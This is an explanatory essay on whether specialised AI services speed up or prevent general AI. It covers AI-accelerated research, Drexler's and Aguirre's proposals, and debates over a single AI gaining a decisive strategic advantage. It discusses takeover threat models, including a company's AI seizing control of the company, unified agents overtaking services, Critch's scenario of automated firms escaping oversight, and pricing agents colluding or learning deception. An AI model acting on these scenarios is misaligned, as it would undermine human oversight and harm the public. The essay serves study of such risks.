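A specialist that finds faster code or better settings for a training run saves researchers time, and one that improves chip designs gives them more computing for their money. Specialists can also help train general models. For example, Stockfish can supply good moves for any number of chess positions, and a program like Lean can check whether a model's practice proofs are valid. This help is most useful where the specialist evaluates answers better than the general model can.

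Specialised AI can also speed up AGI less directly, by earning money that funds it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better again. They think it is self-evident that this already happens within AI companies. But revenue from specialised AI only speeds up AGI this way if it reaches someone building AGI. The maker of a legal product that runs on Claude pays Anthropic for every request, but a company that makes heart monitors may spend its profits on improving them.

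The research route matters most to Drexler's case because he expects many separate services to speed up AI research, rather than one agent that rewrites itself until it is superhuman at everything. He points out that such an agent would have to be very good at developing AI before it was good at everything else. Its makers could use that skill in their own projects straight away, and would have no strong reason to keep it inside one opaque agent.

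### A search system that improves chips and training

Google DeepMind has documented one system that does some of this. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a program that searches for better algorithms:

1. People provide a starting program and an automatic test that can score any version of it.
2. AlphaEvolve selects promising earlier versions from a database and puts them into a prompt.
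3. Two Gemini models, one fast and one more powerful, suggest changes to the code.
4. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the new versions, adds them to the database and repeats the process.

It found a rule for scheduling jobs in data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. It simplified a circuit in one of Google's forthcoming AI chips. It also made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

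Those last two figures show that speeding up one routine may do little to shorten training as a whole. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time. If that cut total training time by 1%, the routine must have taken up only about 5% of it, so even eliminating the routine would save only about 5%. The saving in researchers' time may be more important. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduced the work of optimising such a routine from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

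A year later, Google's engineers were using it regularly to design chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days the system also found better rules for what a computer keeps in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months.

AlphaEvolve does a fairly narrow job, because it can only work on problems where a computer can run and score the solutions, but its ideas come from a general model. By contrast, *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, as a specialised network trained by reinforcement learning. AlphaTensor worked only on multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying them makes up most of the arithmetic in AI. AlphaEvolve then beat AlphaTensor at this task by finding a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969.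 For matrices of that size, AlphaTensor had found improvements only in binary arithmetic.

AlphaEvolve supports Drexler's claim that automating research doesn't require a general agent that chooses its own goals, since people choose the problem, write the test and decide whether to use the result. It is much weaker evidence that narrow systems would be enough, because it relies on Gemini, a general-purpose model, for its suggestions.

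General models can also improve specialised ones. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve improved a specialised model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, cutting errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also improved a model for managing electricity grids, raising the share of attempts that found workable solutions from 14% to over 88%.

### How much research does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that the share Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and "collaborates" if it does large chunks under close direction. Claude did one or the other in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. About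 30,000 agents were working on the company's busiest internal platform at any one time.

These are Anthropic's ratings of its own work. The company based them on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risk. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the figures.

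The share of work that AI leads also differs from the overall speed-up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude also sped up another 64% of the work by 50%, research would go 1.9 times as fast. Real speed-ups should be smaller, because people still have to supervise the work that Claude leads. The share could even rise without any speed-up, if researchers gave Claude many extra tasks that they would otherwise have skipped.

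Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up is in this range. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The AI Futures Project's later figure of 1.7 is consistent with this, although it is based on METR's estimates, which covered a wide range.

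Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time.

Claude may eventually take over more of the reviewing and planning as well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research from its code and data, AI went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the test fifteen months later. Reproducing results is useful in research, but the ability to choose which experiment to run is harder to test.

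All these measurements are of Claude and other general models, so they are evidence that general AI speeds up the development of more general AI. They don't measure how fast research would go if researchers had only specialised AI, which Drexler's argument depends on.

### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

If AI speeds up research and research improves AI, progress might keep accelerating even with a fixed number of researchers and chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would happen. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. In simplified notation, their condition for acceleration is

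a + b × c > 1

where

- a is the percentage increase in the rate of new improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, leaving aside any help from better AI
- b is the percentage increase in that rate when AI capability rises by 1%
- c is the percentage increase in AI capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

For example, if a is 0.4, b is 1 and c is 0.4, the total is 0.8 and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, b rises to 2 and the total rises to 1.2, so growth speeds up. In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, a on its own is well below 1, because improvements get harder to find.

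Cunningham and colleagues apply this to current AI using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Ho and colleagues developed from benchmark scores. They estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents. That figure comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it could be quite inaccurate. They infer that AI has not reached the 15% threshold, but they think the effect has been growing and don't rule out reaching it soon.

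In their model, Cunningham and colleagues also separate the "narrow" ability to improve algorithms from the "broad" abilities that most of the economy needs. Only the narrow ability has to feed back into research, so AI could keep getting better at optimising code without similar progress in law or management, perhaps because good data on those jobs is scarce. In that case, narrow AI would accelerate its own progress while AGI could still be a long way off. The researchers accept that narrow progress may eventually spill over into broader abilities.

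Even narrow acceleration may come in short bursts. Suppose training a model has two stages that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. Making that stage ten times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million. Making it a hundred times cheaper saves only another $4.5 million. After that, almost all further savings must come from the first stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing a new kind of network. AlphaEvolve, which depends on automatic tests, fits this pattern.

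The speed of progress doesn't show whether this feedback has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures whether each improvement leads to larger or smaller ones later, using a number similar to a disease's reproduction number. Progress can be rapid while this number is below 1, for instance because companies are spending more on chips. The number can also rise above 1 before progress visibly accelerates. Better estimates of how useful AI is in research would therefore be more informative than another year of rising benchmark scores.

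### If specialists meet the demand

Specialised AI could delay AGI by making it less worth building. Drexler rejects the idea that general agents would be so valuable that people will inevitably build them. He says people want tasks done, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or treating a patient. If AI services can do all of these, and other services can develop whatever is missing, an AGI agent adds little. He thinks even military and economic competition creates demand for these services rather than for AGI.

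Specialised AI can reduce both the demand for a general system and the cost of supplying it. For example, a general system might do work worth $100 billion a year and cost $40 billion a year to develop and run. If specialised systems already do $70 billion of this work equally well, the general system adds only $30 billion and isn't worth building. But if they also improve chips and training methods enough to halve its cost to $20 billion, it is worth building again.

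Drexler acknowledges that advanced AI services would lower the barriers to AGI. He says that because so many people want to build it, they will probably succeed unless somebody actively prevents them. His argument about demand is more a reason to think we could do without AGI than a prediction that we will.

There is little sign so far that specialist AI has reduced demand for general models, since their developers earn far more than most specialist companies. Those developers might have grown even faster if fewer researchers and investors had chosen specialist firms, but we can't tell from revenue figures.

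Part of the explanation may be that some buyers want to replace whole jobs. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks this is what attracts the largest companies. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he says they hope to capture a significant share of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output by automating human labour, while governments fear that a rival will get there first. Collections of specialists are less suited to replacing whole jobs, because most jobs include many small tasks that come up too rarely to justify a specialist for each. This advantage of general AI would shrink if Drexler's development service could build specialists very cheaply.

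### Choosing tools over AGI

Aguirre doesn't expect the market to hold back AGI, so he wants governments to do it. He reads A, G and I as three separate properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo is highly intelligent but narrow. A small language model is general but not very intelligent, and a program that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems with high levels of all three, and that we should build controllable "Tool AI" instead.

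His plan has several parts:

- Reporting: companies would report the computing that goes into their larger models.
- Limits: no AI output could depend on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, including training, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations a second. The first limit was larger than any training run at the time. The second is equivalent to very roughly 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, going by Aguirre's own conversion.
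- Liability: developers of systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. They could avoid this by showing that a system was narrow, weak, passive or reliably controllable.
- Licences: regulators would require stronger evidence of safety for more capable systems.

These limits would hardly affect the best-known specialised AI systems in science. Aguirre says AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. He thinks governments could enforce the limits through the few companies that make advanced AI chips and through security features in the chips.

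Tool AI doesn't have to be narrow, however. Keep the Future Human defines it as a combination of narrow AI, general AI of about human level and guaranteed control. Aguirre also suggests that a developer could produce a superhuman specialist with nearly human general ability by spending half of a fixed computing budget on general training and half on a small range of tasks. Drawing on Drexler, he would allow people to combine such components into a general, highly capable system, as long as they could monitor and control the whole.

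Regulators would have to tighten the computing limits as algorithms improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3.5 to 10 a year, counting every stage of development. At those rates, regulators would have to lower a cap of 10²⁷ operations to between about 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ after three years to keep the same limit on ability. Aguirre accepts that limits on computing may eventually become irrelevant, but argues that the plan would still gain valuable time.

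Research tools make it harder to permit specialised AI while preventing AGI. Aguirre says it would be wise to ban AI that can improve itself autonomously, but a search system that people direct, like AlphaEvolve, could presumably remain legal. If many companies used such tools to make training more efficient, the tools would help weaken the limits meant to prevent AGI. A policy that permits specialised AI might therefore need a separate rule for tools specialised in AI research. Aguirre suggests something similar for virology, where he would regulate even a narrow, passive expert system more closely because of what it could help people do.

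"A Narrow Path", another proposal that Aguirre discusses, is stricter. It would ban some kinds of AI and put all work on the most advanced systems under a single international body. Aguirre supports it too, but thinks it would need even more political will than his own plan.

Some prominent proposals in 2026 have sought to slow AI development rather than limit its generality. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called for a global mechanism, with verification, to slow or pause work on the most advanced models. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged a broader slowdown in September, and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules. The most advanced models are nearly all general, so a slowdown aimed at them would probably leave specialised systems like AlphaFold unaffected. But its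 purpose would be to delay general AI, whereas Aguirre wants to stop short of full AGI until people know how to control it.

### Do tools become agents?

The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that people will be content with AI tools that only give them information to act on. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents, which act for themselves, will sell better and learn better.

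The commercial argument is that people slow things down. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make a decision, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of the decision. Removing the supervisor removes this limit. Customers also tend to want a result rather than advice. A driver who asks for directions would often rather be at the destination. In chess contests that let people use engines, the human partners at first made the engines stronger, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing games because of human mistakes.

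Gwern's less obvious argument is that an agent can learn more than a tool because it can choose what to look at next, while a tool learns from whatever data people give it. For example, a medical trial can learn more from the same number of patients if it assigns more of them to the treatments whose effects are still uncertain. An AI system can similarly benefit from choosing which examples to train on, how long to think or when to look something up. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so it should never do worse than a tool.

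Gwern acknowledges that this last step depends on the agent knowing when not to act. Current models are not very good at this. In the tests by Li and colleagues, all ten models did worse on average when they had a wider choice of tools, even though they could have ignored the ones they didn't need.

Another reply is that people will build agents, but most of an agent's intelligence will come from a large model that learned by prediction. A model like GPT-3.5 got nearly all its training from predicting text that people had already written, and only a little extra training turned it into a chatbot. Developers have since spent much more on reinforcement learning, which has shifted the balance somewhat towards Gwern's view, but today's agents still start from models that learned to predict text.

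The spread of agents since 2025 supports his commercial argument. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of use on its website. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 136.1 million pieces of public work by coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub up to late August 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had produced 77% of them. The count covers only work that identifies the agent, and a "piece" can be anything from a small saved change to a large proposed one, so it is a better measure of how widely people use agents than of how much the work is worth.

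These figures don't measure whether agents learn better, because a company can sell a very successful agent whose underlying model learned almost everything from old text. This is also a problem for Aguirre, because if most of the ability is already in the prediction model, someone who has the model can turn it into an agent with relatively little work. Aguirre accepts that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous.

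But an agent isn't necessarily general, and a general system isn't necessarily an agent:

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape for a chemist | a chatbot that only answers questions |
| Agent | a trading program that buys and sells shares by itself | a coding agent that plans and carries out a long project |

Gwern's argument is about the move from tool to agent. A trading program can run for years without a human supervisor or any knowledge of law or medicine. Greater autonomy creates demand for generality only when an agent's job is open-ended enough to bring up unexpected problems. An agent that runs a shop may have to deal with a burst pipe, a late delivery and a tax inspection, and it can't rely on a person to do what it can't.

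The commercial pressure that Gwern describes may turn many specialised systems into narrow agents, such as self-driving cars, which Aguirre's plan would still allow under ordinary safety rules. But the plan's rule that capable general systems must stay passive would be harder to maintain, because their owners could make them much more useful by letting them act.

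## How much power would a general system gain in a world of capable specialists?

A general system that acts for its owner would gain little power if everyone else had systems just as good, but it might gain a great deal if it were far ahead. With a big enough lead, it would have what Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), calls a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to dominate the world. An actor could have this advantage without using it, perhaps out of caution or conscience.

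Bostrom's argument for a single winner starts with the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which may let the leading project pull away from the second. He thought much would depend on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. Suppose the second project is six months behind when the leader reaches human level. If the transition takes one month, the leader finishes five months before its rival reaches human level. If it takes ten years, the rival is 95% of the way through when the leader finishes.

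Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, had already defended the fast version against the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records their arguments on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. Yudkowsky predicted "a fast, local increase in capability", as quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. "Fast" meant weeks or hours, and "local" meant in one place rather than across the economy. He expected the resulting system to be far smarter than anything else and able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades.

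### Many small pieces

Hanson thought ability comes mostly from many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, which different teams discover, sell and copy. His collected debate with Yudkowsky opens with his essay on "UberTool", an imaginary company whose tools are so good at improving each other that it plans to take over much of the world economy. Hanson asked whether an investor should believe the company. The inventor Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s. His team built the computer mouse and many other tools, partly to help it build better tools, but other companies made most of the later progress.

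Suppose that AI progress depends on 1,000 advances of similar size, and that the best project finds 50 of them. Keeping those 50 secret gives it a modest advantage, but it falls far behind if the other projects withhold their 950. A single project can pull far ahead of the others only if a few advances matter much more than the rest, or if it finds a large share of all the advances itself.

Since then, several companies have built models of similar ability within months of each other, as Hanson's view suggests. But next-word prediction turned out to work for a wide range of tasks, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture of intelligence than to a huge collection of separate tools.

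### Can a gradual race have one winner?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that domination doesn't require a sudden jump in AI capabilities. He assumed that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30% chance that one project could then dominate the world if it chose to.

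His evidence came from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910 about nine times in ten. So a country with a 30-year lead could probably have conquered everyone else. He reasoned that a three-year lead should be enough if progress is 10 times faster, and about four months if it is 100 times faster.

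Kokotajlo also answered the objection that no project can out-invent the rest of the world combined. He argued that a project doesn't have to, because it can use everything others publish as well as its own secrets. He didn't expect spying to speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

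He later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone speeds up, a follower can close the same gap in ideas much sooner. The illustrative numbers below assume that progress starts at ten ideas a year, that the leader is three years ahead, and that domination takes a lead equal to 30 years of progress at that speed.

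| | At ten ideas a year | After a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Lead needed to dominate | 30 years, or 300 ideas | 3 years, or 300 ideas |
| Actual lead, if the extra ideas are public | 3 years, or 30 ideas | about 4 months, or 30 ideas |
| Actual lead, if each project finds its own ideas in secret | 3 years, or 30 ideas | 3 years, or 300 ideas |

The leader gets no closer to domination if ideas are public. If they are secret, the follower stays three years behind, and the gap in capability grows as both projects accelerate. A gradual race can therefore still have one winner, but only if most of the progress stays inside the projects that make it.

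Kokotajlo kept part of his conclusion. He thought that a company would probably have enough of an advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. It could gain control of the US government without a war, through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective. By then, the company's own AI might already have gained control of the company.

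### Leads measured in months

Current leads in AI are short. The top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks. In May 2026, the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

To see what such a lead might be worth, suppose that ability doubles every four months. With a lead of L months, the leader's ability exceeds the follower's by a factor of

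2^(L/4)

If ability doubles every four months, a four-month lead is a factor of 2 and a twelve-month lead is a factor of 8. If it doubles every two months, the same leads are factors of 4 and 64. A lead of the same length therefore gives a larger advantage as progress accelerates, which also shows why secrecy matters so much.

But eight times the ability does not give a system eight times the power. Suppose "ability" means the length of task that a system can reliably complete, and that a leader's system can manage 16 hours while a follower's can manage eight. On a six-hour task, such as repairing software, the leader has no advantage. On a 12-hour task, it can succeed where the follower usually fails. The value of the lead depends on whether anything important, such as breaking into a rival's network, takes between eight and 16 hours. Power also comes from money, factories, armies and the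 law, none of which doubles every four months.

Computing power can matter more than a small difference between models. If a university has a hundredth of the leader's computing power and downloads an open model half as capable as the leader's, the shortage of computing power is the bigger problem. Training another generation of human researchers takes years, but Genewein and colleagues point out that a company with AI systems that do research could run about 20 times as many of them within hours by putting other work aside, or within weeks by installing more chips.

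Relatively few owners control this computing power. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. About three-quarters of the total performance was in the United States. Their data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Public rankings can also miss the most capable models, because developers use some models before releasing them and may never release others. The new method of attacking the mathematics behind encryption came from unreleased versions of Claude. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, according to The Next Web. In both cases, outsiders learned what the model could do when its developer chose to announce it. A system four months behind the best public model may therefore be further behind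 the best model that exists.

### Great ability and great power

Drexler has a different objection to the argument for a single winner. He thinks it assumes that a superintelligent agent would arrive in a world with nothing else like it. An agent that would dominate today's world might be unremarkable in one that already has highly capable services.

Drexler finds support in Bostrom's own definitions. Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that an AI could have, including hacking, strategic planning and social manipulation. An agent has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so no two agents can have the same one at once. Drexler uses "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by today's standards, whether or not others have it too. A modern fighter jet, for example, would have given any country a superpower in 1910, but it is now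 a supercapability because dozens of air forces have one.

A world with strong services could also prepare for hostile agents before anyone built them. In Drexler's outline, some AI teams would invent attacks while others designed defences. The simulated attackers could have better technology than anyone expects, and the defenders would have to show that they could still win with far greater resources. People would then deploy the defences that worked, watch for anyone acquiring dangerous physical capabilities, and intervene when necessary. He thinks this could keep the world stable even if some superintelligent agents didn't share our values.

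The plan depends on strong services being widely available, on defence being feasible, and on people actually making the preparations.

Drexler has a good case that strong services will be widely available. Many groups do AI research, and anyone who has a trained system can run many copies of it for different purposes, so he finds it hard to imagine one system with more ability than all the others put together. The short leads on Epoch's index support his view. But he accepts that wide gaps could open between the leader and everyone else if progress became very fast and depended on private tools. The index would not show such a gap if the leader kept its best models to itself.

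His order of events has held up less well, because companies already sell general models that can act as agents. Defenders can use these models too, and a good defence doesn't have to be narrow. But they have lost much of the head start that the plan relied on.

### Can the defenders win?

Drexler's evidence that defence is feasible includes seL4, the core of an operating system, whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. But seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in the Linux kernel. The proof also holds only if the hardware works as described, and it can't stop an attacker from tricking an employee into handing over a password.

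AI could extend this kind of protection to much more software. The OpenAI project that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel also drafted fixes for them. If defenders run such a search first, attackers have fewer flaws to find. But people still have to install the fixes. If a flaw affects a million machines and owners patch 99% of them in the first month, 10,000 are still open to attack.

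The balance between attack and defence will probably vary with the kind of attack. Software owners can patch every copy of a flawed program, but nobody can send people a similar update against a new virus. Drexler's proposed exercises would help find weak points in both areas, but they can test only attacks that a person or an AI has thought of. He therefore proposes a large margin of safety, which is sensible engineering but makes the defence more expensive.

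### Who would prepare?

Preparation is the weakest of the three premises, and Drexler openly sets aside most of the political questions it raises. His plan calls for surveillance good enough to put a reliable upper limit on what any untrustworthy actor could physically do. Governments, the most powerful actors, would have to allow inspections. He hopes cautious governments might find enough common interest to agree.

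However, according to research on international competition cited by Genewein and colleagues, states that adopt technologies that increase their power tend to survive and expand, while those that refuse tend to lose influence. A government that spends its AI budget on defences for everyone may fall behind one that spends it on its own growth.

The security services might also create the concentration of power they are supposed to prevent. If an organisation can watch every dangerous laboratory and data centre, and has overwhelming resources to intervene, it may have a decisive strategic advantage itself. Several governments could divide the system so that each could check the others, but it would then respond more slowly and need more agreement. Drexler acknowledges that his plan raises deep questions about laws and constitutions.

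Some researchers have hoped that one extremely powerful AI with the right values would take control and look after everyone. Drexler rejects this alternative, arguing that people don't agree on what the right values are and wouldn't trust any system to apply them. Powerful states would also try to stop such a system before it took over. A shared defence requires agreement only on physical security, though even that would be hard to reach.

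### Would unified agents overtake services?

In his post on Thinking Complete, Richard Ngo doubts that AI services will protect anyone for long, even if they come first. Once the technology exists to build unified agents with unlimited goals, he expects these agents to overtake even superintelligent collections of services, because the agents would have a more efficient internal structure and put more effort into improving themselves. He doesn't want to rely on all the world's governments to prevent this, because people are bad at global coordination.

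It matters in this argument how long "eventually" is. Suppose a new agent starts with half the ability of the best collection of services, and improves by 10% a month while the collection improves by 8%. The agent catches up after about 38 months. If the defenders notice it early, they have about three years to respond, and they can use similar agents themselves. If the agent instead improves by 50% a month, it catches up in just over two months.

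Overtaking the best collection of AI services is also easier than dominating the world. To be a superpower by Bostrom's definition, an agent has to exceed the combined ability of everyone else, including other unified agents. Ngo's argument is better support for the claim that services will lose their lead than for the claim that a single agent will take it. He expects companies to combine their AI services into systems with goals like maximising shareholder value. Since there are many companies, this might at first produce many such systems.

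### A customer for every specialist

A general system can use the specialists instead of competing with them, so it can do more as the number of good specialists grows.

A general system's rivals can have access to the same specialists, so the effect on its relative power depends on how each side uses them. Suppose a general system can do 10 units of useful work alone, and a rival company with ordinary staff and software can do 5.

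| What the specialists do | General system | Rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| no specialists | 10 | 5 | 2 to 1 |
| double what each side can do | 20 | 10 | 2 to 1 |
| triple the general system's work but only double the rival's | 30 | 10 | 3 to 1 |
| add 50 units of work to each side | 60 | 55 | 1.1 to 1 |

A protein predictor probably belongs in one of the middle rows, since it is worth more to someone who can plan and interpret many experiments. A program that blocks intrusions automatically belongs in the last row, because it protects a small company almost as well as a large one. Specialists therefore strengthen the general system's position when they need skilful direction, and weaken it when they can finish the job alone. General models do not always direct tools well. GPT-5, for example, searched the web less well when it had a larger set of tools.

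The owners of specialists can also refuse to serve a customer they fear, or they can limit its use, log its requests or charge it more. These measures don't work for programs that anyone can download, such as Stockfish. A general system that is good at developing AI might also train its own replacements for the specialists it can't download.

A boycott would also need most of the important suppliers to join. Kokotajlo doubts that a similar coalition against a leading AI project would work as well as a trade embargo. He thinks AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face, so rivals can't share it as easily as they can stop shipping goods. His objection is weaker for specialised services, which their owners can sell or withhold without explaining how they work.

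### Many systems, few owners

One AI system could dominate a market even if the market has a million agents. Genewein and colleagues note that a whole population of agents could be copies of one system, as many of today's groups of agents already are. Developers can copy both the software and its memories exactly, then start or stop copies as needed. The copies can also share what they learn far faster than people can.

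The number of systems, the number of underlying models and the number of owners can therefore be very different:

| | One owner | Many owners |
|---|---|---|
| One underlying model | a company runs a million copies for its own research | thousands of companies download and adapt the same open model |
| Many models | a company has separate systems for chips, drugs and software | rival companies and governments each develop their own |

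In the left-hand column, power could be unipolar no matter how many agents there are. In the right-hand column, power is more evenly divided, unless one owner has most of the computing power. If many companies used the same model, they would share its weaknesses even if none of them controlled the others.

If thousands of law firms and hospitals rent one developer's model, each customer decides what its copies work on, but the developer can change the model, raise the price or end the service for all of them. An open model gives customers more independence, because its developer can't take back copies they have already downloaded.

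Large groups of AI agents may also be easier to run centrally than large groups of people. The head of a company can talk to only a few employees a day, so companies need layers of managers, and information gets lost between them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could literally talk to every employee. If so, one limit on the size of human organisations would matter much less, and a single owner with enough computing power could coordinate a workforce that would be unmanageable today.

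They don't predict that this form of organisation will win. Future AI societies might consist of huge groups of similar agents that cooperate closely, or of very diverse specialists and generalists that compete in markets.

### What researchers expect

There is little survey evidence on whether one AI system or many will hold power. Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports an undated survey of 32 AI researchers with PhDs. About 58% expected AI to stay fragmented after it surpassed human intelligence, 21% expected it to unite, and 21% answered "neither" or "both". These percentages match 14, 5 and 5 answers out of 24, so some of the 32 probably didn't answer this question. If those 24 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share expecting fragmentation would be about 39% to 76%.

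Respondents who expected fragmentation most often cited competition. James Hughes thought it unlikely that a Chinese government AI would merge with one from Google or Russia. Hanson, another respondent, said the world has always been fragmented because coordination is very hard. Roman Yampolskiy instead expected the best algorithms and shared data to converge on one superintelligence, and Eyal Amir expected a central data hub to take the whole market. None of the respondents who expected intelligence to rise gradually thought AI would unite, which roughly fits Bostrom's argument about speed.

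Emerj's question combined several possibilities that may not occur together. A "fragmented" world could contain AIs with competing goals or separate AIs for different kinds of task, and a single company could own all of the task-specific AIs. Some researchers who predicted many systems may therefore have had no view on whether those systems would have many owners.

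## What are the dangers and safeguards in a world of many capable systems?

A world of many capable AI systems could go badly wrong even if power stays divided among many owners. Each system might do roughly what its owner asked and pose no danger alone, yet together they could push people out of important decisions, keep prices high or pass on each other's mistakes. Variety can also protect people, because rival systems can check one another and a failure in one need not bring down the rest.

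### Harm without a villain

The best-known story of this kind comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He calls it the Production Web, and it ends in human extinction:

1. Assistance: technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable business decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly.
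2. Adoption: companies that keep people in charge fall behind, so almost all of them automate.
3. Closed trade: automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with each other until they need nothing from anyone else.
4. Lost oversight: banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies that leave regulators no paper trail. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers are worse off.
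5. Entrenchment: people realise that the companies don't serve their long-term interests, but they now depend on the companies' well-defended factories.
6. Depletion: the companies use up farmland, drinking water or oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand regular reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the strict ones give way. Every version ends the same way. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. So fixing or closing one company would not be enough, and he thinks we'd also have to reduce the pressure to compete.

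The strength of that pressure depends on how much human oversight slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start the same size, and only one has people review its major decisions. If the careful company grows by 10% a year and its rival by 12%, the careful company still has 41% of their combined business after 20 years. If the rival grows by 30%, the careful company has only 3%. Critch's story is plausible only if the gap in growth rates is something like the second one.

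The last step is the hardest to believe. Shareholders need food and clean water, and an AI that served them would spend some money on both, which an economy that rich could easily afford. The story therefore also depends on companies either drifting away from their owners' interests, perhaps because boards keep giving up reviews to save time, or failing to agree on limits they would all prefer.

Keeping a person involved doesn't always help. Critch also imagines a false alarm starting a catastrophic war between two countries that use AI systems to watch for attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officials make the decision but have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack, so the result is the same.

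### Three ways for a group to fail

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. The examples here are illustrative:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | agents with the same goal fail to work together | two self-driving cars each wait for the other at a junction |
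| Conflict | agents with different goals fail to cooperate | two hospitals' purchasing agents both demand most of a scarce drug, and the talks collapse |
| Collusion | agents cooperate when people want them to compete | rival shops' pricing programs keep prices high |

They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another doesn't, and may gain by hiding it.
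- Network effects: a small change to one agent or connection alters the behaviour of the whole network.
- Selection pressures: training or competition favours agents with bad habits, such as deception.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents react to each other in a loop that nobody controls.
- Commitment and trust: agents can't make believable promises, or they make threats that they can't take back.
- Emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has, as in the patchwork hypothesis.
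- Multi-agent security: more agents and connections give attackers more ways in.

Very simple programs can produce a destabilising loop. In 2011, two pricing bots on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to about $24 million. One priced its copy just below its rival's, and the other priced its copy about 27% above the first's, so the price rose by about 27% each round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $24 million after a little over 50 rounds.

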